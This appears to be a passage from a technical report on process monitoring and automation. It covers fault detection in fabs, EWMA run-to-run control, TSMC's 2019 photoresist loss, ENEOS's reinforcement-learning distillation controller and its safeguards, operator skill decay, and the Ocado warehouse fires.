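A single T² limit can keep that false-alarm rate however many sensors it covers, but with many sensors it can miss a fault in one of them. With 1,000 independent sensors, T² averages 1,000 in normal running and the limit is about 1,130. A shift of five standard deviations in one sensor raises that average by only 25, so T² would cross its limit at roughly 1% of readings, whereas that sensor's own three-sigma limit would catch the shift 98% of the time.

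Engineers therefore often compress the data first. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a few combinations of sensors that account for most of the normal variation. The monitoring software computes a score such as T² within those combinations, and separately measures how far the readings are from anything the combinations can reproduce. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) traces PCA's use in process monitoring to the early 1990s.

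### How well learned detectors do

Learned detectors extend this second check to more complicated patterns. One example is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings into a short code and then reconstructs them. Engineers train it only on readings from normal operation, so it should reconstruct abnormal readings much less accurately than normal ones. A large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

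*Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a test for decades. The plant has 53 recorded variables, and detecting its faults is similar to detecting faults in a fab. The researchers trained the detectors only on fault-free data, so every fault was new to the detectors. The LSTM is a neural network that follows readings over time, and the regression ensemble predicts each variable from all the others with ordinary linear regression. The table shows each detector's accuracy, and the last row averages all 17 reported faults.

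| Fault | Three-sigma limits | PCA | Autoencoder | LSTM | Regression ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling-water temperature (step change) | 87% | 85% | 86% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Condenser cooling-water temperature (step change) | 41% | 16% | 66% | 29% | 99.7% |
| Temperature of one feed | 49% | 19% | 19% | 21% | 66% |
| Unknown fault no. 19 | 42% | 9% | 10% | 23% | 69% |
| Average of 17 faults | 73% | 63% | 67% | 76% | 89% |

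The most accurate method is a set of straight-line equations, and the autoencoder is less accurate on average than simple limits. However, accuracy combines missed faults with false alarms, and the published table does not separate them. With 53 independent variables at three-sigma limits, about 13% of normal readings would have at least one variable outside its limits. Ammar Khodja and colleagues summarise the ensemble's detection rates as 80% to 100%, but their table shows rates between 65% and 70% for five of the 17 faults.

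The table also leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) notes that most studies exclude them because researchers widely regard them as undetectable. The paper includes all 20 faults and gets an average ROC-AUC of about 0.77. ROC-AUC is the chance that the detector scores a faulty sample higher than a normal one, so guessing would get 0.5.

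Ammar Khodja and colleagues also trained a network to identify which fault had occurred, using labelled examples of the 20 faults, and it was right 98.76% of the time. A classifier of this kind has no label for a 21st fault, so it will give a new fault one of the 20 existing labels unless engineers add a way to reject unfamiliar patterns. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) likewise warns that detectors trained with examples of anomalies may perform poorly when later faults are different. In an unattended plant, a confident wrong diagnosis may be worse than none, because it can trigger the wrong automatic repair.

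Changes of product also make faults harder to detect. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) compared one detector for all products with separate detectors for each, using the F1 score, which balances missed faults against false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. The shared detector scored 0.46, and the separate detectors averaged 0.53. The shared detector has to accept a wider range of behaviour as normal, so it is more likely to miss a fault. A fab that makes chips for many customers also has to choose between shared and separate detectors.

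Results are worse on real plants than on simulators. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) reports that methods that had done well on a simulator gave "very poor results" in preliminary tests on a real distillation plant. Blakely also found that detection rates on a simulator did not carry over to a real plant, and describes an earlier benchmark by Hartung and colleagues in which none of thirty methods was consistently best. A detection rate from a simulator is weak evidence of how well a detector will work in a fab. A better test would run the detector on the fab's own records, with the false-alarm rate fixed in advance and some kinds of fault left out of its training.

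### Setting the next recipe

Fault detection finds departures from normal, and run-to-run control corrects some of them without stopping production. *The stability and performance of the EWMA and double-EWMA run-to-run controllers* explains that fabs need run-to-run control because they can't measure product quality during processing, so they can only use measurements to adjust the settings for later runs.

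Consider a tool that deposits a film with a target thickness of 100 nanometres (nm). Engineers have found that each second of deposition adds 2 nm. Their model is

thickness = offset + 2 × seconds

where the offset covers everything that makes the film thicker or thinner than expected. It starts at zero, so the recipe is 50 seconds. The controller then repeats two steps.

1. After each run, it subtracts the predicted effect of the recipe (2 × seconds) from the measured thickness. The result is that run's evidence about the offset. It mixes this with the old estimate: new estimate = w × (latest evidence) + (1 − w) × (old estimate).
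2. It sets the next recipe to cancel the estimated offset: seconds = (100 − estimate) / 2.

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Each estimate includes the previous one, so older runs still count, but their influence is multiplied by 1 − w with each new run. Statisticians call this an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA).

Suppose maintenance leaves the tool depositing 8 nm too little, so the true offset is −8. With w = 0.5, the next four runs go as follows.

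| Run | Deposition time | Thickness | Error | New estimate of offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 s | 92 nm | −8 nm | −4 nm |
| 2 | 52 s | 96 nm | −4 nm | −6 nm |
| 3 | 53 s | 98 nm | −2 nm | −7 nm |
| 4 | 53.5 s | 99 nm | −1 nm | −7.5 nm |

The error halves with each run. With w = 1, the second run would have been exactly right, but real measurements scatter, so the controller would treat every random high or low reading as a real change and adjust the next recipe by the full amount.

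The controller can also make things worse if its model is wrong. Write b for the effect per second that the engineers assumed and B for the true effect. If the offset stays constant, substituting the recipe rule into the process gives

next error = (1 − wB/b) × current error

The errors shrink toward zero only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the process is stable when 0 < wB/b < 2. With w = 0.5, the true effect must have the same sign as the effect the engineers assumed and be less than four times as large. If they assumed 2 nm per second and the true effect was 10, the factor would be −1.5. A film 8 nm too thin would be followed by one 12 nm too thick, then one 18 nm too thin.

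Fabs often process several more runs before the first measurement comes back. In *On the stability of MIMO EWMA run-to-run controllers with metrology delay*, Good and Qin analyse how this delay and an inaccurate model can together make the controller unstable. In the example, a delay of one extra run means the controller can tolerate a true effect up to three times the assumed one, instead of four. But if the true effect is less than twice the assumed one, the controller stays stable however long the delay.

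None of these methods uses AI. The controller does one line of arithmetic per run, and an engineer can work out in advance when it will fail.

### How a correction can hide a failing machine

Suppose instead that a part in the deposition tool is slowly failing, so that without correction each run would deposit 0.2 nm less than the last. With w = 0.5 and a correct model, the controller lags slightly behind and the film settles 0.4 nm below target. After 100 runs, the tool would deposit 20 nm less in the original 50 seconds, but the thickness chart still shows a steady 99.6 nm because the controller has raised the deposition time to about 60 seconds.

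By keeping the thickness right, the controller has removed the sign that would have sent someone to look at the tool. Other properties of the film, such as its density, may be getting worse because nothing is correcting them. Eventually the recipe reaches a limit or the part breaks, perhaps during an unattended window. A double EWMA controller, one of the types analysed in *Some properties of EWMA feedback quality adjustment schemes*, also estimates the drift, so it can remove even the 0.4 nm.

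The remedy is to monitor the controller's adjustments as well as the tool's output. An engineer could set a 55-second limit on the deposition time, which the failing tool would reach after about 50 runs, and have an interlock hold the next wafer until someone has inspected the tool. Similarly, when the temperature of the reactor's cooling water changed in the simulated chemical plant, Ammar Khodja and colleagues found the strongest sign of the fault in the cooling-water flow, which the plant's controller adjusts.

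Feedback also makes statistical detection harder in other ways. In *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), PCA-based monitoring detected none of the test faults in a version of this plant. The researchers attributed this to the control loops, which probably produce curved relations between the variables that PCA cannot represent. Methods that can represent such relations did detect faults. The test was hard because each fault affected only one of ten simulated plants.

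A run-to-run controller depends on its measurements. If the thickness gauge starts to read 5 nm too high, the controller will make every film 5 nm too thin, and the gauge will still show the target thickness. Checking the gauge against a reference wafer would catch this error.

### The bad photoresist at TSMC

In January 2019, TSMC ruined thousands of wafers at Fab 14B in Tainan, Taiwan, with a bad batch of photoresist. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating that a fab spreads on a wafer before printing a pattern on it. TSMC (2019) said on 15 February that a component of the batch had been "abnormally treated", which created a foreign polymer in the photoresist. The polymer damaged wafers made with the company's 12- and 16-nanometre processes.

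TSMC discovered the problem on 19 January, when the yield, the share of working chips, departed from normal. By then the photoresist had affected more than 10,000 wafers, according to *Sub standard raw materials responsible for low yield rate* (Chang and Hsu, 2019). TSMC traced the loss to the photoresist and stopped using it.

TSMC's public statements don't explain why its incoming checks passed the batch. The company described the supplier as "well-performing" (Taipei Times, 2019). The most likely explanation is that the tests covered the properties in the specification, and the polymer didn't affect those enough for the tests to detect. TSMC's later changes fit this explanation. Chief executive C. C. Wei listed better in-house tests of incoming material, tighter quality certification by all suppliers, and more monitoring inside and outside the production line (*Q1 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor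 Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2019).

Sparse measurement may have contributed to the delay. In ZDNet Korea's *세미에이아이, AI 포토 공정 수율 최적화 기술 선봬* (2026), an executive at a company that sells AI for this purpose says that fabs measure only about 1% of wafers in the most advanced printing processes, because measuring is slow and expensive. But even at that rate, TSMC would have measured about 100 of the 10,000 affected wafers. If it measured at least that many in 2019, its measurements probably did not show the polymer's effect.

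TSMC's first estimate of the cost was much too low. On 29 January, the company still said its revenue forecast for the quarter would not change, as 凌 reported in *TSMC* (2019). Seventeen days later, it said it would scrap more wafers than planned to protect the quality of deliveries, which would cut first-quarter revenue by about US$550 million and gross margin by 2.6 percentage points.

Most of that revenue was only delayed, because the company expected to make up the scrapped wafers in the next quarter. TSMC's 2019 annual report lists the loss as NT$3.4 billion, or about US$110 million at the exchange rate the company was using that spring. For comparison, a computer virus that hit its production tools in August 2018 cost it NT$2.6 billion.

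TSMC's statements do not mention AI playing a part in the failure or its discovery. The coating tool was applying the wrong liquid, but presumably in the right amount and at the right speed, so a person standing beside it would have had no reason to suspect anything. The empty floor therefore does not explain why the fault was missed.

A fault in an input material is harder to detect than a fault in a machine. When one etching chamber fails, its sensor readings usually change, its wafers look different from those of the chamber next to it, and the fab can send work elsewhere. A bad batch of photoresist is a common-cause failure: it can reach many coating tools at once, so comparing the tools with each other doesn't reveal the fault. A run-to-run controller could make the problem worse. If a polymer contaminating the photoresist slightly changed the width of the printed lines, the controller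 would adjust the exposure to bring the width back to target and leave the polymer in place.

A fab can still limit the damage. If it records which batch of each material went onto each wafer, it can compare yields by batch as well as by tool. It can also try a new batch on a few wafers first, but the final yield may take weeks to appear, and holding all production until then would be expensive. Using the new batch in only one tool out of twenty for those weeks would be cheaper, and would expose about 5% of the wafers.

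### AI in fabs in 2025 and 2026

According to its 2025 annual report, TSMC uses machine learning, neural networks and computer vision in process control, equipment failure detection, wafer inspection and virtual metrology. Virtual metrology predicts the result of a measurement from the tool's own sensor readings, so that every wafer gets at least an estimate. This could shorten the delay before a run-to-run controller responds. It would help less with bad photoresist, because a model whose only inputs are pressures, speeds and temperatures can't detect a polymer that doesn't change them.

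The annual report gives no figures for how many faults these systems catch or how often they raise false alarms. According to the report, customers initiated no product recalls over safety concerns in 2025, but this reflects the whole quality system, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it is due to AI.

The South Korean trade-press article *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026) reports that Intel used a group of AI agents over eight months to look after critical fab equipment, coordinated by software from the vendor Seeq. According to Intel, the agents found signs of trouble 30% faster than before, and a single case saved about US$7.5 million a year. That is a large saving for one case, but companies tend to publicise their best one. The speed figure would be more informative alongside the numbers of false alarms and missed faults.

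Micron uses machine learning to sort wafer defects into known and new patterns. A Micron director told Kumar (2026), in *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection*, that the results differ greatly from those of its earlier classification system, but gave no figures. Recognising new patterns is useful in an unattended fab because the software can then hold the wafers and call an engineer instead of choosing the closest known repair.

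AI is also used to decide which wafers go to which tool. TSMC has built it into its dispatching system and reports faster computation. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) trains agents by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward instead of programmed rules. The agents learned to improve several production targets at once, but in a detailed digital twin rather than a working fab. Outside chipmaking, ENEOS Materials in Japan has already used learned control on a live distillation column.

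TSMC's work with its suppliers is probably more useful than any of these systems for preventing a repeat of the 2019 photoresist problem. TSMC's chemical laboratory monitors the quality of raw materials, and in 2025 the company's experts visited key suppliers to train staff in statistical process control and help set up real-time monitoring of critical processes. If a supplier treats a component abnormally again, the supplier's own sensors may detect the error before the photoresist reaches a fab.

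## The ENEOS distillation column run by a learning controller

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a controller trained by reinforcement learning has set two valves on a distillation column since 2022. It learned its rule by trial and error on a simulator, so engineers couldn't write the rule down and work out when it would fail, as they can with a chip plant's run-to-run controller. The plant needed other grounds for trusting it.

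The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. AI decides only the two valve settings. Conventional software runs the rest of the unit, and people watch it from a control room, so the AI controls one task in a staffed plant. Almost all the figures come from ENEOS Materials, which owns the plant, and Yokogawa, which sells the controller, and both have an interest in the result. Yokogawa also sponsored the most recent account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

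### Two valves every 15 minutes

A distillation column boils a mixture to separate substances with different boiling points. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances it is mixed with, so the separation is delicate, and swings in the column's liquid level can make the product less pure. The heat comes partly from waste heat and partly from steam, which costs money. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, around the clock, to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

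The plant had tried to automate this with two standard methods. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control compares a measurement with its target and calculates a correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond, and sets the targets for the PID loops. Yokogawa (2022) explains that PID works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and APC works poorly when the material's composition changes greatly. The column's feed changed daily, and rain and snow could suddenly change the air temperature.

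These explanations come from the company selling the alternative. A better model might have allowed APC to do the job. The companies compare the AI with operators working by hand and have not published a trial of it against newly tuned APC.

### How the controller learned

The algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed it in 2018 from a method that had been used to train a robotic hand to unscrew bottle caps.

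Reinforcement learning needs a state, a set of actions and a reward. Here the state is a list of measurements, such as the feed rate and temperatures, and an action is a pair of valve settings. The reward is a score that tells the algorithm how good the result was. The companies have not published their formula, but a simple one would be

reward = −(level error)² − c × (steam used)

With c = 1, a level that is 3 percentage points off target carries the same penalty as using 9 tonnes of steam. With c = 10, it carries a smaller penalty than using one tonne, and the controller would learn to let the level drift off target to save steam. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, one of the algorithm's inventors, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning.

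Dynamic policy programming, the core of the method, keeps a number Ψ(s, a) for how strongly it prefers action a in state s. It chooses actions at random, but favours those with higher preferences:

probability of a = e^(ηΨ(s,a)) / (the sum of the same term over all actions)

After an action earns reward r and leads to a new state s′, the algorithm updates the preference:

new Ψ(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) + r + γM(s′) − M(s)

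M is the average preference in a state, weighted by the action probabilities. The constant η sets how strongly the algorithm favours the better actions, and γ sets the weight given to future rewards.

Suppose the level is low and one valve can close a little, stay as it is or open a little, with rewards of −1, 0 and 1. All preferences start at zero, so each move has a probability of 33%. With η = 1 and, for simplicity, γ = 0, updating all three moves once raises the probability of opening the valve to 67%, and a second update raises it to 87%. Because the policy changes gradually, one misleading result has a limited effect, which helps when there are few trials.

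The "kernel" part lets the algorithm estimate preferences in a new state from similar states it has already encountered, so it does not have to visit every possible state. What it learns at a level of 48% also applies, with slightly less weight, at 49%.

"Factorial" means that the algorithm learns preferences for each valve separately, rather than for each combination of moves. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and eight have 390,625, but the algorithm only has to learn about 10 moves for two valves and 40 for eight. However, it may be slow to find a combination that works only when the valves act together.

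Hiroaki Kanokogi, another of the inventors, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials. Each trial is a run on the simulator and can contain many valve moves. Factoring probably explains little of the low number of trials at Yokkaichi, because going from 25 moves to 10 is a modest reduction. Kanokogi credits the knowledge of plant control that Yokogawa built into the algorithm.

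Factoring matters more in large plants. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested a successor that uses a faster approximation of the kernel. On a simulated plant with many connected units, it learned a stable policy without a model of the process, increased output and performed comparably to the best model-based control. That is impressive for a method that starts without a model, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning controls a plant better than good conventional methods do.

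A learning controller may still be more practical. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) points out that a trained policy needs very little computation during operation, whereas conventional optimisation can become too large to solve when it must account for random disturbances.

### From the simulator to the valves

The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and operating data. The algorithm learned on the simulator, so its early mistakes, which might have flooded or drained a real column, did no damage.

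The engineers next checked the trained model against past data. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) describes a Yokogawa and JSR project that is almost certainly this one. The project used a year of records from the real equipment as test data and restricted the model's output to the range allowed for safe operation.

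Past data can show whether the model's suggestions were stable and what it would have done when problems occurred, but not how the column would have responded, because the records contain only the results of the operators' moves. The same is true of live data while the model isn't yet controlling the column. At that stage, the team also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with the model's instructions. If the engineers couldn't explain the model's behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training it.

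For the following six months, operators reviewed the AI's suggestions and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the computer system they use to run the plant. This gave the first evidence of how the real column responded to the AI's choices. At one round of suggestions every 15 minutes, six months would give about 17,500 rounds. The share of suggestions that operators rejected, and whether it fell over time, would be very useful for judging the model, but the companies have not released this data.

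### Thirty-five days, a year, and four years

On 17 January 2022 the AI began setting the valves directly. It ran for 35 days (840 hours), until 21 February, without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification.

Operators were uneasy during the trial. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The answer was presumably no, since nobody took over, and the column was fine. But the operators could override the AI and still asked first, during a trial whose purpose was a long uninterrupted run. A plant that relies on its operators to stop the AI has to make clear that they can do so without permission.

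After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for about a year. The companies report that the column ran stably while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C between winter and summer, and that it used 40% less steam than under manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the 40% is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that was a quarter of all the steam the column used, the saving for the whole column would be 10%. The periods compared also differed in weather and feed, though those differences alone are unlikely to account for a 40% reduction.

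The two companies' accounts disagree about what happened after the shutdown. The 2023 announcement cites as evidence of robustness that "the same AI control model" could stay in use after the plant was modified. Yokogawa's later account says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. The announcement may mean that the old version would still have worked, or it may count a revised version as the same model. Either way, the 35 days and the year that followed probably did not test one unchanged controller, and the claim that it can keep working after changes to the plant without retraining needs better evidence.

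In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that the AI had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, with no problems related to the model. This is a good operating record, but it is far too short to show the very low failure rates expected of a safety function.

The record also covers just one column. Sakura's team chose it because the task had a clear objective, useful data and frequent manual work, and left alone the loops that PID and APC already handled well. The plant's staff would like to use the AI in polymerization, the next stage of production, but expect that to be difficult. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a Yokogawa consultant mentions a trial at the oil company Aramco in which several learned controllers worked together, and a trial at a Japanese brewery that cut fermentation from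 336 hours to 240. The consultant estimates that a typical project takes one to two years, so adoption is slow even if the algorithm learns quickly.

### What each safeguard would catch

Sakura said of the design that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The other barriers are conventional, and each guards against a different kind of failure.

Rule-based limits restrict the settings the AI can choose. If an unfamiliar combination of readings led it to move a valve from 40% open to 100%, a limit might hold the valve at 55%. But limits wouldn't stop a series of slightly wrong settings that are all within the permitted range.

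Such a series would gradually fill or drain the column, and the DCS alarms should catch that. The AI normally keeps the level within 5% of its target. An alarm set somewhat outside this band would therefore alert an operator early, but it only helps if the operator responds correctly.

An interlock doesn't need an operator. It might, for example, shut off the heat when the liquid level is dangerously low. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the ministries' council, also separates interlocks from rule-based limits. The limits restrict or overwrite the AI's output, while interlocks are independent safety systems that protect the equipment regardless of what the AI does.

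These layers can still fail together. If the level gauge sticks at its normal reading while the column drains, the AI makes no correction and the alarm doesn't sound. An interlock detects this common-cause failure only if it has its own sensor. The safeguards also wouldn't detect a slow loss of efficiency. The AI could hold the level steady while using a tenth more steam than necessary for months, and the waste would go undetected until someone compared the steam bills.

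The last safeguard is to switch off the AI and return to normal DCS operation if the software crashes, the connection is lost or an operator distrusts the AI's behaviour. But the DCS never managed these two valves by itself. Before the AI, a person adjusted them every 15 minutes, so the fallback depends on a skill that operators no longer need day to day.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for events that almost never happen, and their skill fades without use. When they do take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job is harder than the manual work they used to do. They also have to work out what the process has been doing, which someone who had been adjusting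 valves all shift would already know. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. At Yokkaichi the AI has taken over about 35,000 rounds of adjustment a year, so an operator who joined after 2022 may never have run the column by hand for a whole shift.

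Experiments support much of this, but they suggest that some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse at these tasks.

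That is bad news for the column's operators. The physical part of their job is typing a number, and the difficult part is predicting how the level will change after both valves move and the rain starts. Such predictions are much closer to the skills the pilots had trouble with.

People also monitor automation less effectively when it works well. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers two manual flight tasks while automation monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 80% when it varied. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, so the effect depends on being busy with something else. Control-room operators usually are, and after four trouble-free years with a controller they have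 good reason to turn their attention elsewhere. But the volunteers were not professionals, and they had no alarms like those in a chemical plant.

Evidence on skill loss from AI itself is newer and mostly comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it a few months after. The study was observational, so patient differences could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared within months in doctors who were still doing the procedure themselves.

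The operators at Yokkaichi, however, say that the AI sometimes moves the valves in ways no person would have thought of, and that they pick up new know-how by watching it. That may well improve their understanding of the column, but it would take a test to show whether they could also run it themselves, and the companies have not published one.

### Drills and automatic fallback

Practice is the obvious remedy, and some evidence supports it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had volunteers do the automated gauge task manually for ten minutes in the middle of a session. The volunteers caught more of the automation's failures after it resumed. Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting Skill Decay*, found that refresher exercises on a simulated process plant helped trainees retain what they had learned.

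ENEOS could do this cheaply, because the simulator that trained the AI could also train people. An instructor could freeze the level gauge or change the feed and see how the operator copes. Bainbridge objected that simulators cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so some practice on the real column would also be useful, with the AI ready to take back control. If each of four crews ran the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, it would be under manual control about 4% of the time, and the average steam saving would fall from 40% to roughly 38%.

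The other remedy is to stop relying on people for the first response. Bainbridge accepted automatic shutdown as the straightforward solution where stopping is simple and inexpensive. Otherwise, the control system could switch to a cruder automatic mode. PID control could not both hold the level and save energy, but it might hold the level if its steam use were unrestricted. Engineers would have to test this mode regularly, since a fallback that never runs can fail unnoticed. Like the AI, it would also need a working level gauge.

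The column is a fairly easy case for either remedy. Operators used to adjust it every 15 minutes, so someone who takes over probably has minutes to think. Bainbridge considered manual takeover workable when a process can be left that long. The skill problem would be worse if the AI were out of service for a week and the crews had to hold the level by hand.

Loss of skill could also weaken the staged handover. The first model had to satisfy veterans who had run the column manually for years, and operators spent six months deciding which of its suggestions to accept. The plant is now developing a new model, meant to hold the level within about 2% of the target instead of 5%. For now, people who remember the manual job can still check its suggestions. In ten or fifteen years, most reviewers may know the column only as the AI runs it, and they would probably judge a new model by how closely it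 resembles the old one.

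## The Ocado warehouse fires of 2019 and 2021

In February 2019 a fire destroyed Ocado's automated grocery warehouse in Andover, in southern England, after the smoke detection failed and staff turned off the sprinklers. Ocado is an online grocer that also sells its technology to other supermarkets. In July 2021 a fire at its warehouse in Erith, on the edge of London, did far less damage. At both sites, robots stored and fetched the goods in a part of the building that people could not enter. A fire there poses much the same problem as a fire in a dark factory, although hundreds of people worked at each site.

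AI had no known part in the Andover fire. Kleinman, who visited the warehouse the year before the fire, describes in *Inside Ocado's burning robotic warehouse* how software directed the robots over a private radio network. But an electrical fault started the fire, ordinary smoke detection missed it, and people decided to turn off the water.

### Two blocks of crates

In a traditional warehouse, aisles for forklift trucks separate the racks. At Andover, Ocado instead packed crates of groceries into two solid blocks, called grids, one at room temperature and one chilled. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes each grid as about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, with no provision for people to enter. Robots drove across the top and lifted out the crates needed for orders, which people packed below.

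The report gives the number of robots as over 500. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), a second report from two months later, gives over 1,000, and Kleinman gives 1,100. The lower figure may date from the warehouse's opening in 2016, when Ocado's publicity showed about 600 robots.

### The night of 5 February 2019

The fire service reconstructed the start of the fire from Ocado's own security cameras.

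| Time | Event | Minutes after ignition |
|---|---|---|
| 01:41 | Electrical arcing ignites a robot as it charges | 0 |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire | 34 |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers start | 45 |
| Soon after 02:26 | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, then on again | not recorded |
| About 02:44 | Staff call the fire service | about 63 |

The time of the call is uncertain. Insurance Journal (2019) puts it at 02:34 and the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire* at 02:44. The later time better fits the fire service's finding that about 30 minutes passed between discovery and the call.

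Firefighters travelled only about two miles and were at work within minutes. But the fire was high in the building, which had no openings at that level, so they had to cut holes in the roof. Ocado told investors that day that all relevant safety measures had gone as planned. The next morning, it said in *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019) that the fire "was not contained as we believed". Part of the roof had collapsed overnight, and crews had withdrawn.

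At the height of the fire, more than 300 firefighters were on site, and about 100 residents left their homes because of a three-tonne cylinder of ammonia, according to BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* (2019). After four days the building was a total loss. Four firefighters inhaled some smoke, and no Ocado staff were hurt. The fire cost Ocado about £100 million and destroyed a tenth of its capacity.

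### Ignition, detection, layout and override

The arcing set fire to a plastic lid on top of the robot. Ocado later said the lid had no practical purpose, according to Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault*. Tesla's battery mats were also unnecessary. Ocado also said it had used that type of charger only at Andover.

Removing one lid and one charger doesn't remove the wider hazard. Roche (2026) recalls in *Warehouses* that designers used to keep electrical equipment out of the storage area, whereas automated vehicles, chargers and control electronics now sit among the goods. Roche represents the sprinkler industry, but the point is hard to dispute. An operator running hundreds of battery-powered machines day and night should expect one to catch fire eventually.

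Andover had an air-sampling smoke detection system, in which a fan draws air through pipes to a sensitive detector. It did not detect the fire "as designed", and the fire service did not explain why in its reports. The smoke may have thinned out or drifted away from the sampling points, since the building held about 500,000 cubic metres of air. Alan Cox, a fire consultant writing in IFSEC Insider, describes lighting test fires in the least favourable spot before accepting such systems, and says they fail surprisingly often. The room-temperature grid, where the fire started, had no heat sensors, although the chilled grid did.

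The missed alarm may also have left the robots running above the fire. Ocado says a safety system stops them when the fire alarm sounds, so unless staff stopped them by hand, they probably kept going for at least half an hour.

The layout then made the fire hard for firefighters and water to reach. The International Code Council's *The warehouse of the future… today* explains that tightly packed storage shields a fire from sprinklers, that open-topped crates catch the water before it can run down, and that plastic crates add fuel. The fire service tried foam, hoses and a high-pressure lance that can pierce walls, but none of them worked.

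It is less clear how much harm the five minutes without sprinklers did. The fire service reports that the fire grew significantly in that time and calls the shutdown a significant factor in the sprinklers' failure. BAFSA, the British sprinkler trade association, argues that the sprinklers could have kept the fire small for many hours if staff had left the water on. Both had some reason to blame people rather than the sprinklers, because BAFSA's members sell sprinklers and the fire authority was using the report to reaffirm its policy of promoting them. The fire service was also reviewing its own performance.

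Still, five minutes can matter a lot once a fire is established. Fire engineers often assume that heat output grows with the square of time. On the curve they label "fast", a fire reaches about 1 megawatt after two and a half minutes and 4 megawatts after five. The Andover fire must have grown much more slowly at first, because heat opens sprinklers and these took 45 minutes to open. Staff therefore probably cut off the water just as the fire was starting to grow quickly. Doing so almost certainly made the fire worse, but given the shielding and the open crates, it is much less certain that continuous water would have saved the building.

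### Would an empty building have done better?

If nobody had been on site, no one would have turned the sprinklers off. Many sprinkler systems also have a switch that detects flowing water and alerts a monitoring centre. If the Andover warehouse had been empty but had a working switch, the centre could have called the fire service at about 02:27, roughly 17 minutes before the staff did. The engineer saw the fire eleven minutes before the sprinklers opened, but the staff spent that time and longer trying to put it out themselves before calling.

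On the other hand, only the engineer detected the fire before the sprinklers did. An empty site depends entirely on its alarms, and at Andover the alarm meant to give early warning had just failed. If the link to the monitoring centre had failed too, the fire might have burned until someone outside noticed it.

Andover is also a biased sample of how staff respond to fires, because no fire authority writes a report when a worker puts out a smouldering charger with an extinguisher. A warehouse with no staff would avoid their occasional disastrous mistakes but would also lose all those small successes.

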